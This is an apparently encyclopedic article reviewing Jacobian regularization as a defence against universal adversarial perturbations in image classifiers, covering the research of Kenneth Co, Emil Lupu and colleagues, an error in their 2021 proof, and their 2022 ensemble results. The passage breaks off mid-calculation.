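# Jacobian regularization against universal adversarial perturbations: the work of Kenneth Co, Emil Lupu and colleagues

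## Universal perturbations, Jacobians and the research at Imperial College

Jacobian regularization trains a neural network so that small changes to its input cause only small changes in its output. In 2021 Kenneth Co, David Martinez Rego and Emil Lupu, all working in London, proposed it as a defence against universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs), which are small fixed patterns that make a classifier mislabel almost any image they are added to. A year later, with Zhongyuan Hau, they combined the method with ensembles, which pool the outputs of several networks.

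### One change for many images

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained network misclassifies it. A faint pattern added to a photograph of a tabby cat, for instance, can make a network classify it as a shower curtain. Most of these attacks are per-input attacks. The attacker, usually with full access to the network, searches for a change that moves one image into another class, and has to start a new search for each image.

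Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that an attacker can use one perturbation on many images instead of computing a new one for each. Their algorithm goes through a set of images, building up the perturbation as it goes. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that takes the image to a class boundary, then reduces the total if it exceeds the permitted size. They tested it on six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With no pixel value changing by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, the perturbations changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 validation images, none of which had been used to compute them. They normally used 10,000 images to build a perturbation, but for one network 500 images, one for every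 two classes, were enough to change more than 30% of the labels.

Let F(x) be the label that a classifier gives to input x. A UAP is a single vector δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, for which F(x + δ) is wrong for a large share of the inputs x. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation, and ε is the maximum size allowed. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel value. The definition sets no minimum share of inputs, and researchers report the share they measure.

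The papers do not all report the same share of images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted the images whose predicted label changed. *Jacobian Ensembles Improve Robustness Trade-offs to Adversarial Attacks* (Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues, 2022) reports the universal evasion rate (UER), which is the share of images whose predicted label differs from the true one. This includes images that the network would have misclassified anyway, so a network with 76% clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) has a UER of 24% before any attack.

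A shared perturbation is practical for a real attacker because it needs to be computed only once, in advance. The attacker can then add it to any new image, including one they have never seen. They may not need access to the target network either. A perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for the network VGG-19 changed more than 53% of labels on each of the five other networks. Because the pattern does not depend on the scene, an attacker can also print it as a patch and place it in a camera's view. A patch fits the definition only loosely, since it changes a few pixels a lot rather than every pixel a little, so an ℓ∞ bound describes it poorly. Co and colleagues cite demonstrations against cameras and LiDAR, the laser ranging that many self-driving cars use.

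The problem persists in newer networks. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from the vulnerability of deep networks to UAPs and look for stronger ones. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) notes that UAPs have spread to text classification and image retrieval.

### What the Jacobian measures

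Before a classifier names a class it computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, f(x), and the class with the highest logit wins. The input-output Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input value, taken at x. It has a row for each class and a column for each input value, so a network that sorts 224 × 224 colour images into 1,000 classes has a Jacobian of 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. For a small δ, the derivatives predict the new logits:

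f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they are linear within each of many small regions of the input space. For these networks, the formula is exact when x and x + δ lie in the same region and an estimate otherwise.

A toy case shows how the formula works. Suppose an image has two pixels, with values between 0 and 1, and a network that tells buses from trucks gives it the logits 2.0 for bus and 1.4 for truck. Let the Jacobian at this image be:

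| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bus logit | 3 | 1 |
| Truck logit | −1 | −3 |

If an attacker darkens both pixels by 0.1, so that δ = (−0.1, −0.1), the bus logit changes by 3 × (−0.1) + 1 × (−0.1) = −0.4 and drops to 1.6. The truck logit rises by 0.4 to 1.8, so the model now labels the image a truck. If the attacker instead darkens the first pixel by 0.1 and brightens the second by 0.1, the perturbation is equally large but has a different direction. Both logits then fall by 0.2, and the label stays the same.

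The first δ has a Euclidean length of about 0.141 and moves the logits by a length of about 0.566, so the matrix stretches it by a factor of 4. The matrix stretches the other δ by a factor of 2, and every other direction by a factor between 2 and 4. These two factors are the singular values of the matrix, and the corresponding input directions, "both pixels together" and "one up, one down", are its right singular vectors. The largest singular value, 4, is the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(9 + 1 + 1 + 9) ≈ 4.47, which is also √(4² + 2²). It is never smaller than the spectral norm, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the largest stretch. The Frobenius norm also takes much less computation than the spectral norm.

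A second image has logits 1.9 and 1.5 and Jacobian rows (2, 1) and (−1, −2). Darkening both pixels by 0.1 changes the logits to 1.6 and 1.8, so the network misclassifies this bus as a truck too. A third image has logits 2.0 and 1.4, like the first, but its Jacobian rows are (1, −3) and (−3, 1). The same darkening raises both logits by 0.2, so the classification doesn't change. This image is just as fragile as the first, but in a different direction. Large Jacobians make single images easy to attack, but a *universal* perturbation also requires the Jacobians of many images to stretch the same direction.

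### Two earlier uses of the Jacobian

Jacobians were used to construct universal perturbations before they were used to defend against them. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) reasoned that if perturbations are small enough for the linear approximation to hold, a good universal perturbation can be computed directly from the Jacobians, without locating the class boundaries. They took the Jacobians of a hidden layer, rather than of the logits, at a batch of images, stacked them vertically, and looked for the single input direction that the resulting matrix stretches most.

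Khrulkov and Oseledets estimated that storing the matrix for 64 images would take roughly 30 terabytes, so they used the power method, which only needs products of the matrix with a vector. In its simplest form, the method starts with any direction, multiplies it by J and then by the transpose of J, rescales the result and repeats. Without the rescaling, the toy matrix above takes (1, 0) to (10, 6), then (136, 120), then (2080, 2016), approaching the direction in which both pixels change equally. Khrulkov and Oseledets used a version adapted to other norms so that they could limit the largest pixel change.

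With 64 images, they built a perturbation that changed the labels of about 60% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images on VGG-19, at the same pixel budget of 10. With 16 images, the figure was still 56%. By their reading of the earlier results, the boundary-based algorithm needed about 3,000 images to reach about 60%. This suggests that images share the stretched directions, since a pattern built from so few images would otherwise be unlikely to work on so many others.

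The size of the stretch was a less reliable guide. It roughly tracked vulnerability across networks, but not across the layers of a single network. ResNet50 had much smaller singular values than the two VGG networks, and its best perturbation reached only 44%. In VGG-19, however, the layer with a singular value of 785 gave the 60% perturbation, while a later layer with a value of 3,064 gave 52%. Khrulkov and Oseledets nevertheless suggested adding the norm of the hidden-layer Jacobians to the training objective as a defence, and left that for future work.

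Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, did train with such a penalty, on the Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian, but their target was per-input attacks. Their main argument concerns the distance from an image to the nearest class boundary. To first order, the Euclidean length d of the smallest perturbation that changes the label satisfies

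d ≥ (gap between the top logit and the runner-up) / (√2 × ‖J(x)‖F)

where ‖J(x)‖F is the Frobenius norm. For the first toy image the gap is 0.6 and the bound comes to 0.095. The true figure is 0.106, which corresponds to darkening each pixel by 0.075. Halve every entry of the Jacobian while keeping the gap, and an attacker needs a perturbation twice as long. The catch is in "while keeping the gap", because a network can also shrink its Jacobian by shrinking all its logits, and then nothing has been gained. The ordinary training loss has to hold the gap open while the penalty pulls the other way.

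In their experiments it mostly did. They added the penalty in a second phase, after normal training, and measured the smallest successful perturbation found by DeepFool, a per-input attack, as a fraction of the image's norm. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average rose from 20.7% to 34.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 99.08% to 98.44%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the average rose from 1.2% to 3.4% and clean accuracy from 88.79% to 89.16%.

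The paper discusses universal perturbations only in a theoretical aside. Other researchers had found that small universal perturbations succeed more often where class boundaries curve in a particular way, and Jakubovitz and Giryes argued that a smaller Jacobian discourages that curvature. They did not test this experimentally. Their argument is also shaky because they replace the second derivatives of the logits with products of first derivatives. In a piecewise linear network, such as the one they trained on MNIST, those second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

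By 2018, one pair of researchers had used Jacobians to build universal attacks and had proposed a penalty that they did not try. Another pair had tried a penalty, but not against universal attacks. Co, Rego and Lupu (2021) combined these ideas in *Jacobian regularization for mitigating universal adversarial perturbations*. They bounded the effect of a UAP by the norm of a stacked Jacobian, a tall matrix made up of the Jacobians of many inputs, then trained networks with the penalty and attacked them with UAPs.

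### The group at Imperial College London

Emil Lupu is Professor of Computer Systems at Imperial College London and heads its Resilient Information Systems Security Group, according to the college's page *Professor Emil Lupu*. Co was a doctoral student there. In an interview with the British Council, Co said he had come to computing from mathematics, having earned a combined bachelor's and master's degree at Johns Hopkins University and competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

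The group first spent some years studying attacks. Co, de Maupeou, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) found in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* that the noise patterns graphics programmers use to draw clouds or marble already work as UAPs. A single pattern could mislead a network on up to 90% of a dataset, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the network's internals. In *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019) then found that networks that rely more on the shapes of objects than on their textures are no more robust to UAPs. Each of the four networks they tested misclassified between 88% and 93% of images when attacked with a UAP made for it.

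Combining three of these networks by voting raised accuracy under the worst UAP from about 8% to 20%, but nobody had computed a UAP against the combined system, as a determined attacker would. The 2019 paper described this as "greatly improving" robustness. Co's thesis later described it as a "marginal improvement", which seems fairer.

These results shaped the choice of defence. If graphics noise works as an attack, and retraining on different images only replaces one set of effective patterns with another, then there are very many UAPs. In its account of the group's research, Imperial College London questions adversarial training (training on inputs that an attack has perturbed) because it "can only patch this attack surface with training examples". Penalizing the Jacobian looked more systematic because it acts on the network's sensitivity in every direction, regardless of which patterns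 the defender thought of.

The 2021 paper went online in April of that year and appeared at the International Conference on Artificial Neural Networks (ICANN) in September. The paper on ensembles went online in April 2022 and appeared at ICANN that September. DataSpartan, a London company where Martinez Rego worked, funded Co's research, and Co listed it as a second affiliation alongside Imperial. He drew on both papers in his doctoral thesis, Co (2022), *Understanding and mitigating universal adversarial perturbations for computer vision neural networks*, which he completed in October 2022 under Lupu and Ben Glocker. The thesis also contains a separate defence, a detector that monitors the activations of a network's hidden layers for signs of a UAP at run time.

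## The 2021 bound on universal perturbations and the error in its proof

In 2021 Co and colleagues tried to explain why penalizing the Jacobian at each individual image should also reduce the effect of a single perturbation applied to many images. They gave a short proof of an upper bound on the stacked Jacobian, which also limits how far a UAP can move the logits of N inputs. The bound is correct, but one line of the proof is false, and the paper's explanation of what makes a perturbation universal depends on that line.

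### The attacker's objective

To attack a single input, an attacker looks for the δ that makes ‖J(x)δ‖, the change in the logits, as large as possible. For N inputs, Co and colleagues add up the N changes and maximize the total:

maximize Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)δ‖_q over all δ with ‖δ‖_p = 1

The letters p and q stand for whichever norms are used to measure the perturbation and the logits. Considering only perturbations of length 1 is enough because, in the linear approximation, doubling a perturbation doubles the change in the logits.

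The next step replaces the sum with one matrix, the stacked Jacobian J_N, formed by placing the N Jacobians one above another. For a network that sorts 28 × 28 images into ten classes, J_N has 10N rows and 784 columns. The product J_N δ lists the logit changes of all N inputs. Co and colleagues state that the same δ maximizes both the sum and ‖J_N δ‖_q.

This is not quite right. Khrulkov and Oseledets, whose construction the 2021 paper adapts, summed the q-th powers of the norms, which makes the two problems identical. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) also keeps the exponent. Without it, the two problems can have different solutions. For example, if J(x₁) = [2 0], J(x₂) = [0 1] and both norms are Euclidean, the sum of the two changes is largest in the direction (2, 1), where it reaches √5 ≈ 2.24 for a perturbation of length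 1, but the stacked matrix stretches the direction (1, 0) most, by a factor of 2. The error matters little because the sum of N Euclidean lengths is at most √N times the length of J_N δ, so bounding the norm of the stacked matrix still bounds the sum.

Co and colleagues then bound the stacked matrix by its Frobenius norm:

‖J_N δ‖ ≤ ‖J_N‖F × ‖δ‖

Co and colleagues state this inequality for any p and q, but it is guaranteed only when ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean norm, or a norm at least as large, and q is at least 2. It can fail with the ℓ∞ norm. For example, the matrix [1 1] maps δ = (1, 1) to 2, which exceeds the product of the matrix's Frobenius norm, √2, and the ℓ∞ norm of δ, 1.

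### Proposition 1 and Equation 9

To bound the Frobenius norm of J_N in turn, the paper uses an inner product of matrices. For two matrices A and B of the same shape, ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Proposition 1 is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for this product:

⟨A, B⟩ ≤ ‖A‖F × ‖B‖F

If the entries of A and B are listed as two vectors, the proposition is the familiar fact that a dot product never exceeds the product of the vectors' lengths. Co and colleagues give a longer proof, using the singular vectors and singular values of both matrices, to find out when the two sides are equal. The sides are equal when A and B have the same singular vectors and proportional singular values, which means that one matrix is a positive multiple of the other.

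They then expand the squared Frobenius norm of the stacked Jacobian into a double sum over all pairs of inputs, and apply Proposition 1 to each pair:

‖J_N‖F² = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨J(xᵢ), J(xⱼ)⟩ ≤ Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖J(xᵢ)‖F × ‖J(xⱼ)‖F

Taking the square root gives Equation 9, the paper's main theoretical result:

‖J_N‖F ≤ (Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖J(xᵢ)‖F × ‖J(xⱼ)‖F)^½

According to the paper, the two sides of the bound are equal if and only if every pair of Jacobians has the same singular vectors and proportional singular values. If so, the stacked Jacobian would be largest when the Jacobians of different inputs are aligned, and penalizing each Jacobian would limit the size of the stacked one.

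### The double sum

The equals sign in the expansion is wrong. A squared Frobenius norm is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and stacking matrices neither adds entries nor multiplies any entry by another. Hence

‖J_N‖F² = Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖F²

with N terms, where the paper has N². The extra terms, those with i ≠ j, come from a different matrix, J(x₁) + J(x₂) + … + J(x_N), in which the Jacobians are added together entry by entry. The double sum is the squared Frobenius norm of that matrix.

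The squared norm of the stacked Jacobian and the double sum can differ even for two one-pixel inputs and a single logit. Let J(x₁) = [1] and J(x₂) = [−1]. The stacked Jacobian is a column with the entries 1 and −1, so its squared norm is 2. The double sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. If J(x₂) is [1] instead, the squared norm is still 2, but the double sum is 4.

Equation 9 survives this by luck. The double sum on its right-hand side is the square of Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖F, so the equation amounts to

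‖J_N‖F ≤ Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖F

which is true because the root of a sum of squares never exceeds the plain sum. It is a loose bound, though. When all N norms are equal, the right side is √N times too large, or about 32 times for 1,000 images. The equality condition is simply false. Two inputs that both have the Jacobian [1] satisfy it perfectly, yet the left side is √2 and the right side is 2. Once two inputs have non-zero Jacobians, the sides can never be equal.

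Correcting the proof strengthens the case for JR as a defence. JR adds to the training loss λ/2 times the average of ‖J(xᵢ)‖F² over a mini-batch, the small group of inputs that the network trains on at each step. By the corrected identity, that average equals the squared Frobenius norm of the mini-batch's stacked Jacobian, divided by the number of inputs. Training with JR therefore penalizes this norm directly, and no inequality is needed to relate the JR penalty to the stacked matrix.

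The error does more damage to the paper's explanation of universality. Without cross terms, the Frobenius norm of J_N depends only on the sizes of the individual Jacobians, not on their directions, so the argument is only about single images. Co and colleagues present their bound as extending earlier per-input theory to UAPs, but a per-input bound such as the one by Jakubovitz and Giryes already covers every small perturbation of an image, including one that the attacker also adds to other images.

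Imperial's repository lists the revised manuscript of September 2021, which contains the false line, as the accepted version of Co and colleagues' paper. In their 2022 paper on ensembles, Co and colleagues cite the earlier work as a reason to restrict the Frobenius norm, but do not restate or correct the proof. The abstract of Co's thesis lists theoretical bounds for JR combined with ensembles among the results and does not mention a correction.

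### Where shared directions matter

The intuition behind the proof is sound, but it belongs to the spectral norm. Write σ(A) for the spectral norm of a matrix A. For the stacked Jacobian,

σ(J_N)² = the largest value of Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)δ‖² over all δ of Euclidean length 1

Here the same δ applies to all the inputs. The value is at most Σᵢ σ(J(xᵢ))², and it equals this sum only if a single direction is a top right singular vector of every Jacobian.

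The toy network that distinguishes buses from trucks shows the effect. Its Jacobian has rows (3, 1) and (−1, −3) at the first image, and (1, −3) and (−3, 1) at the third, which is just as fragile but in a different direction. Stacking the first Jacobian on a copy of itself gives a Frobenius norm of √40 ≈ 6.32 and a spectral norm of √32 ≈ 5.66. Stacking it on the third image's Jacobian gives the same Frobenius norm but a spectral norm of only √20 ≈ 4.47.

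The gap widens with more images. Suppose that each of N Jacobians stretches one direction by s and maps every direction perpendicular to it to zero. Then σ(J_N) is √N × s if the N directions coincide, but only s if they are all at right angles to one another. The Frobenius norm is √N × s in both cases.

Trained networks are partway towards the first of these extremes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest fooling perturbation for many images on the network CaffeNet, scaled each one to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. Its singular values fell off much faster than those of a matrix of random directions, so the perturbations lay mostly in a few shared dimensions. A random vector of Euclidean length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors changed the labels of nearly 38% of images not used in the calculation. Random vectors of the same length from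 the whole input space changed the labels of 10%.

### The cosine similarity of two Jacobians

Proposition 1 has a second use in the 2021 paper. Dividing its left side by its right side gives the cosine similarity of two Jacobians:

sim(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨J(xᵢ), J(xⱼ)⟩ / (‖J(xᵢ)‖F × ‖J(xⱼ)‖F)

Co and colleagues propose this quantity, which lies between −1 and 1, as a measure of how strongly two inputs share adversarial perturbations. It takes less computation than running attacks on every pair of inputs, and it requires no choice of budget, step size or number of iterations.

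They applied it to LeNet, a small image classifier, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The Jacobians are 10 × 784 matrices, and two unrelated random matrices of that size would typically have a similarity within about 0.01 of zero.

The theory does not predict how JR affects this similarity. Shrinking every Jacobian by the same factor does not change the similarity, and the Frobenius penalty has no term for how well the Jacobians align.

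A similarity of 1 means that one Jacobian is a positive multiple of the other, so the two inputs have exactly the same sensitive directions. (Co and colleagues at one point give identical singular vectors as the whole condition, but the singular values must also be proportional.) Even then, a pattern that fools one input may not fool the other, and one pattern can fool both inputs when the similarity is low. The table pairs the first toy image, a bus, with four possible partners. The winning logit leads by 0.6 in every image.

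| Partner of the bus image | Cosine similarity | σ of the stacked pair | Shortest perturbation that flips both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bus with the same Jacobian | 1 | 5.66 | 0.106 |
| The third toy image, also a bus | 0 | 4.47 | 0.150 |
| A truck with every entry's sign reversed | −1 | 5.66 | 0.106 |
| A truck with the same Jacobian | 1 | 5.66 | None exists |

If the truck's Jacobian has the opposite signs to the bus's, the same darkening that turns the bus into a truck also turns the truck into a bus. If the two Jacobians are equal, any change that pushes the bus towards "truck" pushes the truck further into its own class.

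Two Jacobians can also have a similarity of 0 when their images fully share a weakness. Suppose that a network has four classes, cat, dog, car and van, and that brightening one pixel turns a certain cat into a dog and a certain car into a van. Suppose also that only the cat and dog rows of the Jacobian are non-zero for the cat image, and only the car and van rows for the car image. The two Jacobians then have no non-zero entries in the same positions, so their inner product is zero. The cosine depends on which logits change as well as which pixels change them, but an untargeted UAP only requires the pixels to be the same. Comparing the top right-singular vectors of the two Jacobians, up to sign, would be a more direct test.

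The abstract of the 2021 paper describes the similarity as "highly correlated" with the observed robustness. The correlation is hard to interpret if the networks also differ in the size of their Jacobians, as networks trained with and without JR do, because smaller Jacobians can make a network more robust whatever their direction. Separating the two effects would require several networks with about the same Jacobian norms but different similarities.

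### From logits to labels

Even perfectly aligned Jacobians describe the network only near the original images. For a piecewise linear network, the exact change in the logits is δ multiplied by the average Jacobian along the straight line from x to x + δ. JR penalizes the Jacobian at x, and the proof does not limit its growth along the rest of the line.

A first-order argument also ignores the shape of the class boundaries. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) reports that UAPs lie in directions along which the boundary curves around most images, although the algorithm that computes UAPs does not search for curvature. Along random directions, the boundary was nearly flat by comparison. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) adds that a curved boundary isn't necessarily easier to attack than a flat one, because the difficulty of attacking a single input depends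 on its distance to the boundary. In neural networks, however, greater curvature does seem to accompany greater vulnerability, and the Jacobian at one point does not capture that curvature.

The Frobenius bound also applies to perturbations of limited Euclidean length, while researchers usually limit the largest change to any pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). On a 28 × 28 image, changing all 784 pixels by ε gives a Euclidean length of √784 × ε = 28ε. In the 2022 tests, Co and colleagues set ε between 0.10 and 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1, which allowed Euclidean lengths of up to 2.8 at the smallest ε and 7.0 at the largest. If one logit depends on a single pixel with a derivative of 1, and another depends on all 784 pixels with derivatives of 1/28 each, both contribute the same amount to the squared Frobenius norm, but an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can move the first logit by ε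 and the second by 28ε.

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, study per-input attacks and match the penalty to the attack. They pair the squared Frobenius norm with an ℓ2 budget, and the sum of the absolute values of all the Jacobian's entries with an ℓ∞ budget. For the two logits above, the sums are 1 and 28, the same ratio as the damage. Wu and Li's bounds are also first-order approximations.

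The most basic limit of Equation 9 is that it bounds how far the logits move, while a classifier's label depends only on which logit is highest. Dividing all of a network's logits by 10 shrinks every Jacobian and the bound tenfold but changes no label on any image, attacked or clean. Some logit movement also cannot change the label. In the first toy image, the "one up, one down" direction moves both logits equally, and it accounts for 4 of the 20 units in the squared Frobenius norm.

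A bound on misclassification needs the gap between the top logit and the runner-up. To first order, δ can change the label of an image with gap m only if ‖J(x)δ‖ is at least m/√2. If δ changes the labels of k images, all with gaps of at least m, the squares of their logit changes therefore add up to at least k × m²/2. They cannot add up to more than σ(J_N)² × ‖δ‖², so

k ≤ 2 × σ(J_N)² × ‖δ‖² / m²

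For the bus image and its double, a perturbation of length 0.106 gives a limit of k = 2, and the perturbation does flip both. For the bus image and the third toy image, the same length gives a limit of 1.25, so the perturbation can flip at most one of them. Dividing all the logits by 10 divides both σ(J_N) and m by 10, so the limit on k does not change.

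## What the Jacobian penalty gains in robustness and costs in accuracy

A UAP can change only a few labels if the stacked Jacobian is small compared with the gaps between the top two logits. Training therefore has to shrink the Jacobians while keeping the gaps wide. Co and colleagues tested this on single networks in 2021 and reported much better robustness with no loss of accuracy on two datasets. When they tested ensembles in 2022, they reported a substantial loss of accuracy on one of the same datasets.

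### The training loss and a cheap way to compute it

For a mini-batch of B images, JR minimizes

L = L_class + (λ/2) × (1/B) × Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖F²

L_class is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the true class. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

The obvious way to compute the penalty is slow. A backward pass, the procedure that networks use to compute derivatives, gives the derivatives of one number with respect to every input value. The Jacobian has one row per class, so the exact penalty needs ten passes for ten digits and 1,000 for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, get by with a single pass per image:

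1. Draw a random direction v of length 1, with one component per class.
2. Multiply each logit by its component of v and add up the results.
3. Use one backward pass to differentiate that sum with respect to the input, which gives vᵀJ(x).
4. Square the length of this vector and multiply by C, the number of classes.

The result is a random estimate whose average over all directions v is exactly ‖J(x)‖F². For the first toy image, where the squared norm is 20, the direction (1, 1)/√2 gives an estimate of 8, (1, −1)/√2 gives 32, and (1, 0) gives 20. (One equation in the paper omits the factor C, although the algorithm includes it. Anyone who codes the equation gets a penalty C times too weak.)

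Hoffman and colleagues derive a variance bound that implies the standard deviation of a single estimate can reach about 120% of the true value with ten classes. But each image in a mini-batch gets its own random direction, so the error of the average falls to about 12% over 100 images with similar norms. On MNIST, networks trained with one random direction per image reached almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as networks trained with the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for LeNet on MNIST, and up to about twice as long for ResNet-18, a deeper network, on CIFAR-10. Hoffman and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Varga and others with the same estimator, and add the analysis of its error and the tests against attacks.

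With λ = 0.01, the penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm of LeNet on MNIST from 32.9 to 1.1 and left clean accuracy at about 99%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a small convolutional network's average norm from 115.1 to 4.0 and its clean accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%.

### Single networks in 2021

Co and colleagues used this algorithm to train LeNet on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They computed each UAP with 100 steps of stochastic gradient descent on batches of 200 images, under an ℓ∞ limit ε between 0.10 and 0.30 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Some UAPs were untargeted, and others were targeted, meaning that they push every image towards a class the attacker has chosen. They computed one targeted UAP for each of the ten classes. The targeted success rate (TSR) is the share of test images that the network assigns to the chosen class, averaged here over the ten targets.

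The table compares ordinary training with JR at λ = 0.05, on all 10,000 test images of each dataset.

| | MNIST, ε = 0.20: standard | MNIST, ε = 0.20: JR | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.15: standard | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.15: JR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.92% | 0.90% | 9.16% | 9.15% |
| Untargeted UER | 85.88% | 20.47% | 86.63% | 29.96% |
| Average TSR | 85.94% | 21.57% | 86.33% | 30.59% |

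Clean error differs by two images on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST. The paper's abstract reports an improvement in robustness of "up to four times", which is the MNIST figure (85.88 / 20.47 ≈ 4.2). The ratio on Fashion-MNIST is about 2.9.

These ratios understate the effect, because neither rate can be expected to fall to zero. A network puts every image in exactly one of the ten classes, so its average TSR is 10% even without an attack. JR cut the attacker's gain over this 10% from 75.9 to 11.6 percentage points on MNIST and from 76.3 to 20.6 on Fashion-MNIST. The floor for the UER is the clean error, which is too low on MNIST to matter much.

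JR protects less as ε grows. Co and colleagues describe it as protective up to ε = 0.20 on MNIST and 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST, with UAPs reasonably successful on MNIST from 0.25. The table therefore shows JR at the largest values of ε for which they still call it protective. Some fading is expected because doubling ε quadruples the first-order limit on the number of changed labels. Raising λ helps, but the loss of clean accuracy limits how far it can be raised.

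JR also made the Jacobians of different images less similar. The median cosine similarity between random pairs fell from 0.58 to 0.18 on MNIST and from 0.46 to 0.11 on Fashion-MNIST. With only two networks per dataset, the effect of this change on robustness can't be separated from the effect of smaller Jacobians.

### Ensembles and Theorem 1

In the 2022 paper, Co and colleagues trained several networks, or learners, with the JR loss and tried three ways of combining their outputs. Bagging trains each learner on a different random resample of the training set and averages their outputs. A snapshot ensemble averages the outputs of copies of one network saved at several points in a single training run. Soft voting takes a weighted average of the outputs of separately trained learners. The experiments used 1, 3, 6 or 9 learners and values of λ from 0 to 2, again with LeNet on the same two datasets.

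Theorem 1 is their argument for why ensembles should help. Suppose that every entry of every learner's Jacobian is an independent draw from one normal distribution with mean μ and variance s². If M learners are averaged with equal weights, C is the number of classes and D the number of input values, then the ensemble's Jacobian satisfies

expected ‖J_ens‖F² = C × D × (s²/M + μ²)

For a single learner, the bracketed expression is s² + μ². If μ is zero, nine learners have a ninth of the expected squared norm of one learner, and roughly a third of its norm.

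The algebra is fine, but the result depends on independence. Suppose that two networks have the Jacobians of the first and third toy images at the same input. Each has a squared norm of 20, and their average has a squared norm of 10, as the theorem would suggest. If both networks have the first Jacobian, the average has a squared norm of 20 and the second network has contributed nothing. Without independence, all that convexity guarantees is

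‖J_ens‖F ≤ Σᵢ cᵢ‖Jᵢ‖F

where the cᵢ are the learners' weights. In other words, the ensemble's norm is no larger than the average of its members' norms.

Networks trained for the same task are not really independent. The UAP for VGG-19 also worked on five other networks, which would be unlikely if their sensitive directions were unrelated. The copies in a snapshot ensemble are even less independent, because they come from the same training run.

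The 2022 results allow a rough test. For each model, Co and colleagues computed UAPs from 50 random seeds and kept the most successful. They call the model's average accuracy under attack at ε = 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 its UAP accuracy. For each category, the table shows the model with the highest average of clean and UAP accuracy, weighted equally.

| Dataset and model | λ | Clean accuracy | UAP accuracy | Average of the two |
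|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0 | 99.1% | 31.9% | 65.5% |
| MNIST, 6 bagged learners | 0 | 98.1% | 42.8% | 70.4% |
| MNIST, JR only | 0.05 | 98.4% | 74.2% | 86.3% |
| MNIST, snapshot ensemble of 3 with JR | 0.50 | 97.8% | 82.8% | 90.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 0 | 90.8% | 12.1% | 51.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 9 bagged learners | 0 | 91.2% | 12.7% | 52.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, JR only | 0.10 | 79.0% | 31.2% | 55.1% |
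| Fashion-MNIST, 9 bagged learners with JR | 0.05 | 83.9% | 43.2% | 63.5% |

(The paper prints 50.9 and 51.2 for the two Fashion-MNIST models without JR, which do not match its own columns. The ranking is the same either way.)

On Fashion-MNIST, nine learners without JR reach a UAP accuracy of 12.7%, against 12.1% for one standard network, a much smaller gain than one would hope for from a Jacobian a third of the size. On MNIST, six learners add 11 points, but JR alone adds 42. Theorem 1 doesn't explain the weak result on Fashion-MNIST. The learners' Jacobians could be far from independent, or a smaller norm may not have led to fewer changed labels, but the paper doesn't report the norms of the ensembles' Jacobians, so we can't tell which.

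### The cost in clean accuracy

The best combined model on Fashion-MNIST gains 31.1 points of UAP accuracy over the standard network and loses 6.9 points of clean accuracy. JR alone gains 19.1 and loses 11.8. On MNIST, the combined model loses only 1.3 points of clean accuracy, but its clean error more than doubles, from 0.9% to 2.2%.

These figures do not fit the abstract, in which Co and colleagues describe the method as "maintaining or improving model accuracy". That description would hold on Fashion-MNIST if the combined model were compared with JR alone (83.9% against 79.0%), but on MNIST the combined model is less accurate than JR alone as well. Co and colleagues also write that clean accuracy is noticeably higher with λ between 0 and 0.1 than without JR, on both datasets and in all settings. Yet every Fashion-MNIST model with JR in their table has a λ in that range and is at least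 6.9 points less accurate than the standard network.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often attacks happen. An equal-weight average amounts to assuming that half of all inputs carry the worst UAP the researchers could find. It also favours robustness because UAP accuracy varies much more between models than clean accuracy does. If a is the share of inputs under attack, the combined Fashion-MNIST model gets more images right than the standard one only when

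31.1 × a > 6.9 × (1 − a)

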